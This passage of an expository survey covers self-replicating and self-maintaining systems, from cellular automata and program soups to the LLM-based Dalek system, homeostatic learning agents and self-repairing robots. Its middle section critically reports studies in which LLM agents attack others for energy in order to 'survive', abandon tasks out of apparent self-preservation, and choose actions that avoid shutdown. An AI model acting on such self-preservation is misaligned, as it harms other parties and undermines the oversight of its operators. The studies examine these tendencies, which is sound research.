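With one error per 100,000 squares, about 22% of copying attempts would succeed, so the machine would need four or five attempts for each working copy. With one error per 10,000 squares, it would need nearly four million. The line dies out unless a machine makes, on average, at least one working copy before it breaks down. A real machine could inspect its work and correct mistakes, as cells do when they copy DNA, but inspection takes energy, time and extra machinery. Von Neumann's model shows that self-reproduction is logically possible, but it does not account for these or other resources a physical machine would need.

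### Small replicators and the limits of computing power

*From Idea to Reality*, a history of the field, credits von Neumann with the first design for a self-reproducing machine that is also a general-purpose factory, or universal constructor. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes the judgment that a universal constructor is "absurdly overkill" for self-reproduction alone. In 1984 Christopher Langton designed a loop of only 86 squares that carries its own description and uses it to build another loop. Unlike von Neumann's machine, it can build only loops. Later designers reduced the size to 12 squares and then to 5.

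It is unclear which very small replicators should count as self-replicating. Cotler and colleagues note that red dye spreads through water, but nobody calls it a self-replicating organism. They therefore require at least that the copied pattern does something over time and that the number of copies can grow without limit.

Cotler and colleagues prove that a system can be able to run every possible program without supporting self-reproduction, even though every general-purpose programming language has programs that print their own code. Their counterexample is a one-dimensional cellular automaton with movable heads, each able to carry out any computation a Turing machine can. A head marks the squares it leaves, and it halts for good if it runs into another head or a square that another head has marked. A head can therefore copy stretches of tape within its own territory, but it can neither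 create a second working head nor make use of an existing one.

The proof concerns a world designed to block reproduction, so it does not show that any real machine is unable to reproduce. It does show that unlimited computing power alone is not enough for reproduction. A program that prints its own code produces another description, but not another computer to run it.

### Self-copying programs from random code

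Von Neumann and Langton designed their replicators by hand. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether replicators would appear if nobody designed them. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two pointers along the program, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and form loops.

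In each round, or epoch, the simulation pairs programs at random, joins each pair into a single 128-byte program and runs it. It then cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the soup. Because instructions and data share the same bytes, a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. The simulation doesn't reward programs for copying or for anything else.

Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the whole soup, since many copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. They traced one replicator to a single program at about epoch 2,355 of its run. Another replicator is a loop that copies one byte, moves the two pointers in opposite directions and repeats. This writes the copy backwards, but the copy works because the code reads the same in both directions.

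Replicators appeared about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation. The random starting programs did not sufficiently explain them either, because replicators took over within the first 128 epochs in only 3 of 1,000 runs. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

The result also depends on the programming language. SUBLEQ has a single instruction, and the shortest replicator the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes. A modified version allowed one of 25 bytes. When they placed a replicator in either soup by hand, it often spread, but none arose from random code even after billions of executions. They suspect that the length of the simplest replicator matters a great deal, though other factors probably matter too.

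Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, have since revised part of the explanation. The team, which includes two of the original researchers, built a detector that finds a replicator before it takes over. It runs a program next to random bytes, lets the resulting copy do the same, and continues for five generations in several parallel lines. They could then compare the soup with methods in which programs never interact:

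| Method | Programs tested, on average, before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Running the soup, with programs interacting | 5 million |
| Drawing whole programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Drawing whole programs, with half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
| Mutating 1 byte in 100, all byte values equally likely | 440 million |
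| Mutating 1 byte in 100, with half the bytes instructions or the value 64 | 990,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the pointers exactly one program length apart, so that the copy lands in the right place. Random search can find replicators faster than the soup, so interaction isn't especially good at finding them, although they still need it to spread. But this advantage depends on the researchers choosing the mix of bytes. When all values are equally likely, mutation at this rate is almost 90 times slower than the soup. Knierim and colleagues compare the better mix to a soup already enriched with the precursors of life. The comparison is fair, but someone had to know which bytes to add.

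In these soups a program has nothing to do except copy itself. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added work. They ran 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes on a simulated Z80, a real 8-bit processor, and divided them into 32 groups, each with a polynomial to compute. A program that gave the right output for three random inputs had a probability of

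1 − 0.3 × k/512

of being selected to interact with another program, where k is the average number of steps it used. A correct program that took 256 steps would have an 85% chance, while a program that got the polynomial wrong had a 30% chance. Success brought more opportunities to copy, but the program still had to do the copying.

Over a million epochs, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve polynomials. The first successful replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time, using a chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes of the program, and as they spread, the number of solved polynomials fell. Later replicators used the Z80's built-in instruction for copying a block of memory, which took only a few bytes and left room for arithmetic. When the researchers removed that instruction and its close relatives, a copying loop evolved instead, though much more slowly.

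The researchers also tried a version in which the simulation copied the programs, and these programs solved more of the harder polynomials. A program that carries its own copying code has less room for code that does other work. AI systems may similarly benefit from leaving copying to their operators, though the programs' 32-byte limit is far tighter than any limit AI systems face.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues treat the takeover by replicators as the start of a kind of life. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, reviews the older dispute over whether digital organisms are alive or only models of life, and finds it deadlocked because there is no agreed concept of life. The upkeep of machines does not depend on the answer. Cotler and colleagues observe that the constructor in program soups belongs largely to the host system, which decodes and executes the instructions.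 The programs never copy the processor, so this is copying rather than self-reproduction.

### Patterns that regrow

These models also involve little repair. A damaged program in a soup stays damaged until another program overwrites it. Yet Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, listed self-repair and self-reproduction among the biological phenomena that the field hoped to duplicate in machines.

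*Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), by Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues, is a well-known simulation of repair. It replaces the handwritten rule of an ordinary cellular automaton with a small neural network, and every square in the grid runs an identical copy of that network. Each square holds 16 numbers, four of which set its color and opacity. The network updates them using only the values in that square and its eight neighbors. Training adjusted the network's roughly 8,000 weights until a single starting square grew into a chosen image, such as a lizard.

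Networks with only this training often grew the lizard, which then decayed or swelled because the training had not covered what should happen after the picture was complete. The researchers fixed this by starting some training runs from finished pictures. They also erased round patches from finished pictures during training, and the networks learned to regrow the missing areas.

Regrowing a patch is self-repair and not just compensation. But the damage changes only the numbers in the squares. The network that regrows the patch is separate from the picture, so it stays intact after every cut, whereas damage to a living cell can also destroy the enzymes that would repair it. The researchers also chose which picture counts as undamaged. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that later neural cellular automata have learned to copy patterns with lasting variation.

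### Dalek, a language model in von Neumann's scheme

Dalek, which Wanpeng Xie presented in September 2026, combines copying and repair in one system and adds a large language model. It consists of small programs that exchange messages. A text description lists these programs and their connections. Dalek's constructor, copier and controller use this description much as von Neumann's machine uses G. The language model and a tester, which runs the code the model writes, take the place of the payload.

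Unlike von Neumann's payload, which does nothing during reproduction, Dalek's can write new parts for the machine. If the tester accepts a part, the model has the constructor install it, and a registry adds it to the description so that offspring inherit it. In one test, Xie asked for a short text file when the machine had no tool for writing files. The model's first two attempts to write a tool failed, and the third passed. The machine then installed the tool and used it. The whole process took about 90 seconds. The machine's offspring inherited the tool but not the text file.

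In the most striking repair, Xie removed the controller, and the machine could no longer reproduce. The model then received a 1,451-character message that described what a controller had to do but did not include the old code. It wrote a different controller, which the constructor installed. The whole run took four minutes. The parent and its offspring both reproduced using the new controller.

In a simpler test that needed no language model, Xie deleted the records of one group of programs while the machine was off. After a restart, the constructor compared what was left with the description and rebuilt the missing group.

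Another test shows how much the repairs depended on outside help. Three machines had connected to one another, and each ran a monitoring program meant to restart any neighbor that stopped responding. Xie killed one machine. A neighbor detected the failure, but the model had misformatted the restart command when it wrote the monitor, so the system silently discarded the command. The machine did not identify the error itself. It was given a diagnosis and the old code from outside, and about 70 seconds later the model had written a corrected monitor. The neighbor then restarted the dead machine.

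Xie states that the host computer also supplied execution, storage and networking, while people supplied the tasks and specifications, decided what needed repair and judged whether the result was good enough. Xie therefore uses "self-maintenance" to describe Dalek's mechanism, without implying that Dalek has intentions of its own or is physically independent. Each test with a live language model was run only once, so the results show that these repairs can happen but not how often they would succeed.

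The language model was also outside the machine. It ran on a remote service, and Dalek's description contains the program that calls it. In the controller test, the offspring received a description of about 48,000 characters of text. It started as a new process on an existing computer and received neither the model's weights nor any hardware. Dalek thus carries out von Neumann's full cycle in software, with the host computer serving as his sea of parts.

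Dalek can also suffer damage that it cannot repair. Every change to its structure goes through one program in the constructor, so if that program fails without a successor, the machine cannot install a replacement. A message that crashes the whole machine is worse. The machine keeps a record of unfinished messages, so after a restart it receives the same message and crashes again, even if a neighbor restarts it. A surviving relative can still build a new machine from the description, but the new machine starts without the old one's history.

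## Experiments on learning systems that regulate themselves and keep adapting

In Dalek's tests, a person decided what counted as damage and when a repair was good enough, but organisms have no such supervisor. Hunger and cold drive an animal to find food and shelter before it starves or freezes. Some researchers have tried to give learning programs a similar drive by having them regulate internal quantities. Others study whether a program can keep learning for as long as it runs, since it will need to adjust when its surroundings change.

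### Reward as the relief of a need

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to act in ways that bring more reward over time. Normally a designer writes the rule that sets the rewards. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that the standard theory therefore leaves open what should count as rewarding for a living thing. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) give an influential answer in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, where they derive the reward from the state of the body.

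They describe the body by a list of quantities h₁ to h_N, such as blood sugar and temperature. Each has an ideal value, or set point, h*. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control the shape of the function. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

In the simplest case there is one quantity and n = m = 1, so the drive is the distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 10 and a piece of food adds 2. An agent at level 6 has a drive of 4. Eating raises it to level 8 and lowers its drive to 2, so the reward is 2. An agent at level 9 has a drive of 1. Eating raises it to level 11, where its drive is still 1, so the reward is 0.

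This version has a flaw, because food is worth as much at level 8 as at level 6, whereas animals work harder for food when they are hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin fix this by requiring n > m > 1. For example, n = 4 and m = 2 makes the drive the square of the distance:

| Level before eating | Level after eating | Reward, drive = distance | Reward, drive = distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 16 − 4 = 12 |
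| 8 | 10 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| 9 | 11 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent collecting as much of this reward as possible keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided it values later rewards less than earlier ones. The reason is easiest to see in discrete steps. Let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be the drive at successive steps, and let each step of delay multiply a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The total reward is then

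(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change D₀, so it can raise the total only by lowering the later drives. If γ were 1, the drives in between would cancel, leaving only the first and last. An agent could let its level fall from 10 to 2 and climb back to 10 without lowering its total, since it would receive −8 and then +8. With γ = 0.9, the same detour lowers the total by 0.8 if the agent recovers one step later and by about 5.2 if it recovers ten steps later.

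Agents of this kind can also learn to respond to a disturbance before it happens, which a simple thermostat can't do. Keramati and Gutkin modeled an experiment in which animals received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, shortly after a distinctive cue. The temperature drop was significant on the first day but gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agents learned to start warming themselves when the cue appeared, because warming and ethanol together left them closer to the set point than ethanol alone. They also overheated when the ethanol didn't follow the cue.

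### Simulated bodies with needs

Later researchers combined this reward with neural networks that control a simulated body. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of turning bodily needs into reward and found that the change in drive worked best. The same four researchers published a follow-up simulation study in *Neural Networks* in 2024. According to Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, the agents in that study learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of controlling their internal states, because they had to travel to get food. The reward needed no separate term for movement.

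With homeostatic reinforcement learning, the designer has less to specify, and specifies the body instead of the behavior. The designer still has to list the body's variables, give each a set point and write the rules for how food changes them.

*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that can't sense all its needs equally well. The agent moves around a 6 × 6 grid with two squares of food and two of water. Its hunger and thirst grow at every step, and either can kill it. It also needs air, which runs down while it stands on water, but running out is not lethal. The agent uses active inference, a relative of reinforcement learning in which a program plans actions to bring about its preferred observations, here those of a body with every need met.

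The agent reads its needs through four noisy internal sensors, including a dummy sensor that never carries information. In the comparison agent, each sensor gives the right reading 65% of the time. The attentive agent has the same total accuracy to distribute, but it raises the sensor for the need it estimates to be most urgent to 90%, which leaves about 57% for each of the others. Over 11 layouts, the attentive agent survived all 60 steps in 41% of trials and the comparison agent in 20%. An agent that raised the accuracy of its *least* urgent sensor did worse than either. The task is hard, since even a planner with a perfect model of the environment survived only about 66% of the time.

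The agent with flexible attention did better than one that always attended to hunger when food and water alternated as the more urgent need. In the easiest layouts, where hunger was the main danger, the two did equally well. The flexible agent regulates itself, but the researchers chose its preferred body state, the size of its accuracy budget and the rule for allocating that budget.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) argues that homeostatic parameters are not arbitrary, because they are fundamental to an agent's viability. This is convincing for an animal, whose proteins stop working if it gets too hot. But in a simulation, the programmer also decides what kills the agent. The programmer could make a food level of 10 deadly and a level of 0 ideal, and the learning method would work just as well.

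### A network that can damage its own learning

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* also describes a feature it calls vulnerability, which most simulated needs lack. A vulnerable agent's poor internal state makes that state harder to improve, just as a starving animal may be too weak to hunt. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a simple version of this into a neural network in *Need is All You Need*.

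Their network learns to recognize images of handwritten digits. Its choices affect its own learning rate, which sets how much each example changes its weights. If the rate is too low, the network can't keep up with changes. If it is too high, the weights jump about and the network may never settle on good answers. After classifying a digit, the network decides whether to "ingest" it. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowers the learning rate, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raises it. To decide, the network tests two versions of itself, one that ingested the digit and one that didn't, on a store of recent examples with their correct labels. A network that misreads a digit may therefore ingest the wrong one and become a worse learner.

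Man and colleagues then kept changing the rules by swapping the labels of two digits. After one such swap, images of a 0 carried the label "nine" and had the effects of a 9. They compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate wandered at random:

- With no swaps, the constant network was the most accurate, though the homeostatic network was only slightly behind, and this remained so up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data.
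- With 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the constant network fell almost to guessing. The homeostatic network went on improving.
- When calm and stormy periods alternated, the homeostatic network had the best average accuracy. It raised its learning rate in the storms but hardly lowered it again afterward, which may have hurt its accuracy in the calm periods.
- The randomly varying network was erratic.

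These results show that a network can usefully regulate a quantity on which its own learning depends, but not that vulnerability is the best way to do it. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with standard methods that adjust the learning rate automatically, such as Adam. An ordinary controller that raised the rate whenever errors increased might have done as well without being at risk from its own mistakes. The network searches for whatever rate suits current conditions instead of keeping to a fixed set point, but the researchers decided which digits would help or harm it and supplied the correct labels it used to check its answers.

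The network also can't die. If its learning rate collapses, it classifies badly but keeps running on the same computer and using the same electricity. The vulnerability affects how well the program works but not whether it continues to exist, which depends on whoever is running the experiment.

### Language models under scarcity

Researchers programmed needs into the agents described so far. Large language models get no reward for meeting such needs, yet they sometimes act as if they wanted to survive. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for resources.

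Each agent lives on a 30 × 30 grid and sees only the squares near it. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and finding food adds 50. At each step the model receives a text description of the agent's surroundings, energy and recent notes, then writes out its reasoning and chooses an action. The instructions state that the agent will die if its energy runs out and that it can share energy or kill other agents for theirs, but they don't tell it to stay alive.

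With plenty of food, agents running on GPT-4o-mini gathered energy and reproduced, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. This is weak evidence for the intrinsic drive to reproduce that Masumori and Ikegami think it suggests, because "reproduce" was one of six actions offered to the model at every step, and a program choosing at random would also reproduce once it had the required 150 units of energy. The agents' reproduction is also copying in the sense used here, since each "offspring" is a new entry in the simulation that calls the same model on the same servers.

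In the scarcity experiment, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Masumori and Ikegami ran it with the standard instructions and again with one extra sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked, standard instructions | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared energy, standard instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
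| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One attacking agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." But five of the eight models never attacked. The newer GPT-4.1 was one of them, so the results give little support to the claim in the paper's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive.

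The samples also appear small, since every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials under the standard instructions and in one of six when told it was a game. If six attacks fell at random among those twelve trials, they would split at least this unevenly about 8% of the time, so the effect of the extra sentence is plausible but not firmly established.

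In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told each agent to fetch a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied, and GPT-4o-mini did so half the time. When the path led through poison and the instructions warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal, compliance fell to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.5-Haiku, and to 83% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. It stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro.

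Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task, but they may have been a reasonable judgment that the task was impossible. An agent that dies on the way also fails to deliver the treasure. Even the models that always complied got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, which suggests that the poison killed many agents before they arrived.

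### Could the models be imitating their training text?

Masumori and Ikegami think the behavior comes from training text, because people constantly write about danger, scarcity and staying alive, and a model that learns to predict such writing will pick up its reasoning. They leave open whether the behavior reflects a genuine goal or sophisticated pattern matching.

Indirect evidence suggests that text can have this kind of effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch and varied what the training text contained about AI. They then gave the models situations with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. The misaligned action often helped the AI preserve itself, gain resources or avoid shutdown.

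| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations that the added documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI can change a model's answers about how an AI should act. The evidence is weaker for the effect that matters most here, because extra stories of misbehaving AI changed the answers only slightly, and the change did not carry over to new situations. The questions also covered deception and other misbehavior, not just self-preservation, and the models chose between two answers instead of managing energy over many steps.

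Imitation is still the simplest explanation of the Sugarscape results. The instructions read like the opening of a survival story, and the models had learned from many such stories. The models may also have guessed what the experimenter wanted, since a description of a world with energy, food and death implies that the aim is to stay alive. A better test would keep the rules but replace "energy," "die" and "kill" with neutral words. Masumori and Ikegami tried only slight variations, such as "attack" instead of "attack and kill," and saw similar behavior.

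For self-maintenance, what a behavior achieves matters more than whether its motive is genuine. A model that only imitates a hungry creature could still keep itself supplied if its actions brought in real electricity. In the simulation, however, an agent's energy had no connection to the model's own upkeep. When that energy reached zero, the program deleted the agent, but the language model kept running in a data center. Some later trials have tied agents to budgets of real money.

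### Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn new ones

A system that has to maintain itself for years also needs to adapt to conditions nobody foresaw. Neural networks have two separate problems with this. They can lose old skills as they learn new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and they can become less able to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity.

Networks forget earlier tasks because they store all their skills in the same weights. In a network with a single weight w that multiplies its input, task A might require w = 2 and task B w = 5. Training on A brings w to 2, and training on B afterward moves it to 5, so the network can no longer do A. A large network has enough weights to do both tasks, but ordinary training on B changes any weight if doing so reduces the error on B, including the weights that A depends on.

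One remedy is to make important weights harder to change. Man and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Kirkpatrick and others that slows learning in the parts of a network that matter most for earlier tasks. In the one-weight example, this is like choosing w to minimize

(w − 5)² + c(w − 2)²,

where c is the strength of the protection given to task A. The best value is w = (5 + 2c)/(1 + c). With no protection w is 5, with c = 1 it is 3.5, and with c = 9 it is 2.3, which almost preserves A but hardly learns B. A real network can escape some of this conflict by using different weights for different tasks, but strong protection still leaves less room for new learning. Forgetting is also sometimes the right thing to do. When Man and colleagues swapped two labels, a network that remembered the old ones perfectly would have kept giving wrong answers.

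Loss of plasticity is less obvious because it appears only after long training on changing tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and on reinforcement-learning problems. With standard methods, the networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks, until they learned no better than a shallow network, which has far less capacity to learn complicated patterns.

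One cause is that some of the network's units stop working. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the total becomes negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Slightly changing its incoming weights then does not change the output, so training does not update those weights. These dead units can accumulate over a long training run. Weights can also grow so large that a normal training step barely changes the network's output. Different units can also come to respond in nearly the same way, which leaves the network with fewer distinct features to build on.

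As a remedy, Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a small number of little-used units. The algorithm measures a unit's usefulness by how strongly it responds and how large its outgoing weights are, because both determine how much it contributes to the network's answer. It gives a useless unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb the network's current answers. It then exempts the new unit from resets for a while, because the zero outgoing weights would otherwise cause it to be judged useless and reset at once.

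Resetting little-used units resembles the turnover of parts in a cell more closely than anything else in these experiments, because the network persists while individual units are replaced. But the algorithm that resets the units is not part of the network, and nothing in the network maintains it. Resetting also doesn't prevent forgetting, and could make it worse if a little-used unit stores a skill the system rarely needs, such as how to respond to an unusual emergency.

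### How deployed models adapt

The weights of a deployed language model usually stay fixed, and *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) still describes such a model as a static snapshot. Developers often update their products, but mainly by training a new version to replace the old one. They have practical reasons to prefer this. Many users share the same weights, so a bad lesson learned from one user could affect everyone, and safety test results become less informative once the weights change.

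An AI agent can adapt by keeping notes, even if its weights stay fixed. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) built agents around a language model that retains nothing between sessions. Other programs in each agent record what happened, prompt the model to evaluate how well each action turned out, and write the lessons into a text file on how to behave. They change this file only when the same lesson comes up repeatedly. The agent reads the file each time it starts up, so these lessons can change its behavior.

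The agents also store facts in a network of short statements linked by meaning. After ten weeks, one agent had about 2,700 of these statements, with some 10,200 links between them. Masumori and colleagues asked twelve questions about this agent's past and had a language model score the answers for relevance from 0 to 3. Answers found by following the links averaged 2.53, and answers found by giving the language model an index of the entire memory averaged 2.36. That gap means little with only twelve questions, but following the links used about 28 times less text per question. The amount of text in a full index also grows with the memory, which would become a serious problem for an agent that ran for years.

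This shows that an agent can find its old notes efficiently. Masumori and colleagues have left it to later work to test whether the lessons in the behavior file make an agent act more effectively. Notes avoid catastrophic forgetting because writing a new one doesn't overwrite the model's weights, but they can help only with tasks the fixed model can do once it has read them. An agent can learn from a note which website rejected its last payment, but is much less likely to gain a skill that takes thousands of practice attempts to learn.

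Long-running agents also tend to lose track of their instructions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, explain that tool results, error messages and partial solutions pile up in the text an agent works from, until the original task has little influence on what it does. They propose a remedy based on the work of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, with a fast loop that keeps reminding the agent of its goal and a slow loop that revises the goal, or asks a person about it, when the agent repeatedly strays from it.

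"Goal homeostasis" would be a useful kind of self-regulation, but it would hold steady the agent's attention to a task that someone else assigned.

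## Laboratory robots and cell-based machines that repair or copy their bodies

The agents in these learning experiments regulated simulated bodies or their own software and could not repair a machine. Robots have physical bodies that break and run down. Since the mid-2000s, engineers have built some robots that keep walking after being damaged and others that pick up new parts or assemble copies of themselves. Biologists have meanwhile tried to build living cells from nonliving ingredients. How close any of this work comes to what organisms do depends on the extent to which people supplied the parts, the energy and the standard for judging success.

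### Walking on a broken leg

The simplest response to damage is to work around it. In 2006 the roboticists Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot that did this by modelling its own body. It made test movements, compared its sensor readings with the predictions of many candidate models, and kept the models that fitted best. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the readings no longer matched the predictions, so the robot revised its model and used it to work out a new way of walking.

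Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, dropped the diagnosis. They argue that self-monitoring sensors are expensive and that engineers can't foresee every fault. An injured dog finds out by trial and error which limp hurts least, and it doesn't need to know which bone is broken. Their robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers defined each gait, which is far too many to search through by trial and error on a damaged machine. Their algorithm does most of the searching in advance:

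1. It describes every gait by six numbers, the share of time each leg spends on the ground. With five possible values per leg, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait.
2. Before the robot goes into use, a simulation of the intact robot looks for the fastest gait of each type. After millions of simulated trials, this produces a map of about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds.
3. If the real robot slows down, the algorithm picks a gait from the map that should be fast, with some preference for types it knows little about.
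4. The robot tries the gait for a few seconds and estimates its speed with a depth camera.
5. The algorithm corrects its prediction for that gait and also adjusts its predictions for similar ones. A single bad trial can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits that lean on the damaged leg.
6. It stops once a gait has reached more than 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any gait.

Suppose the map predicts 0.30 meters per second for a gait, but the robot reaches only 0.10 in the first trial. The algorithm lowers its predictions for that gait and its neighbors on the map, which might leave 0.22 as the highest remaining prediction. If the robot reaches 0.21 in the second trial, the search ends, because 0.21 is more than 90% of 0.22 (about 0.20).

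Cully and colleagues compared the gaits found this way with a standard hand-designed gait, running 40 trials per condition:

| Condition of the robot | Standard gait, meters per second | Gait the algorithm found (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
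| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to find a new gait. The same method let a robot arm with eight joints resume dropping a ball into a bin after 14 kinds of damage, usually within 30 seconds.

The robot compensates for the missing leg but does not replace it. If it keeps losing legs, it has fewer workable gaits each time, and eventually none. Later work has mostly made the search more practical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a variant called reset-free trial and error, in which nobody has to carry the robot back to a starting point between trials. This variant also computes its map in advance and relies on some of an intact robot's good behaviors still working after damage.

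### Materials that close their own wounds

Soft robots are made mostly of rubbery materials, which absorb knocks well but are easy to cut. In 2017 Seppe Terryn and colleagues made a gripper, a hand and artificial muscles from a polymer whose cross-links break when it is warmed and re-form as it cools. After the researchers damaged the devices and heated them gently, the devices recovered almost all their performance, and the scars were not weak spots.

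That is self-repair of a material, since the damaged part itself heals. But the researchers supplied the heat, and a polymer that closes its own cuts cannot repair a failed pump or valve.

Machines made of living tissue need less help to repair themselves. Xenobots are clumps of frog cells, less than a millimeter across, that researchers shape into small swimming bodies. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes an experiment in which researchers cut xenobots about halfway through with a scalpel. Cells moved toward the wound, its edges pulled together, and within 15 minutes the cut had closed and the body was round again. None of the xenobots died of the injury. Frog cells already repair wounds, so the researchers did not have to design this ability.

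### Growing by picking up parts

Healing only returns a body to its earlier state. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) wanted robots that could also grow and replace dead parts. They use "robot metabolism" to mean growth in which a robot gets active physical help only from robots made of the same components, and takes in only energy and robot parts of the kinds it already has.

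Their building block, the Truss Link, is a motorized bar that weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimeters. A magnet at each end can swivel, so links snap together at almost any angle. A single link can only crawl forward and back. In the main experiment, six links became a walking robot in stages:

- Three links joined into a triangle and three into a star.
- The triangle and the star joined to form a flat diamond with a tail.
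- The diamond crawled off a small ledge and, leaning on an obstacle, folded itself up into a tetrahedron.
- The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

With the stick, the robot moved 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope. It covered less ground per step but took a step every 16 seconds instead of every 36.

Another experiment comes closer to repair. Each link is programmed to contract and let go when its battery runs low, so that a dead link falls off instead of hindering the rest. After a tetrahedron latched onto a fresh link, the researchers triggered the shutdown of the link it used as a walking stick. The old link dropped off and rolled down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled twice to get into position, picked up the new link and was walking with it about six minutes after the start. This meets the definition of self-repair because the robot replaced a part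 instead of managing without it.

However, a person controlled every link from a keyboard, sometimes by starting short pre-programmed movements. Folding the diamond into a tetrahedron was hard even for a person. Wyder and colleagues made 37 attempts while they adjusted the surroundings and the operator practiced. After the last adjustment, the sixth attempt succeeded. The ledge, obstacle and slope were there to make particular steps possible.

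Wyder and colleagues tested how often these shapes would form without an operator by running 2,000 simulations in which the links moved at random for 20 minutes. The diamond with a tail formed in 44.3% of runs, partly because the links started close together. The tetrahedron never formed. Wyder and colleagues still conclude that links acting at random could "grow" on their own, given more runs and more time, because the operator made a tetrahedron in a few attempts. That inference is weak, since the operator was trying to make one. By the usual statistical rule, no successes in 2,000 runs means the chance per run is probably below about 0.15%, and it could be far lower.

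Real links also perform worse than simulated ones. A triangle crawled 0.34 body lengths per cycle in simulation but only 0.06 on real carpet, largely because the real one kept sliding back.

### Building copies from ready-made pieces

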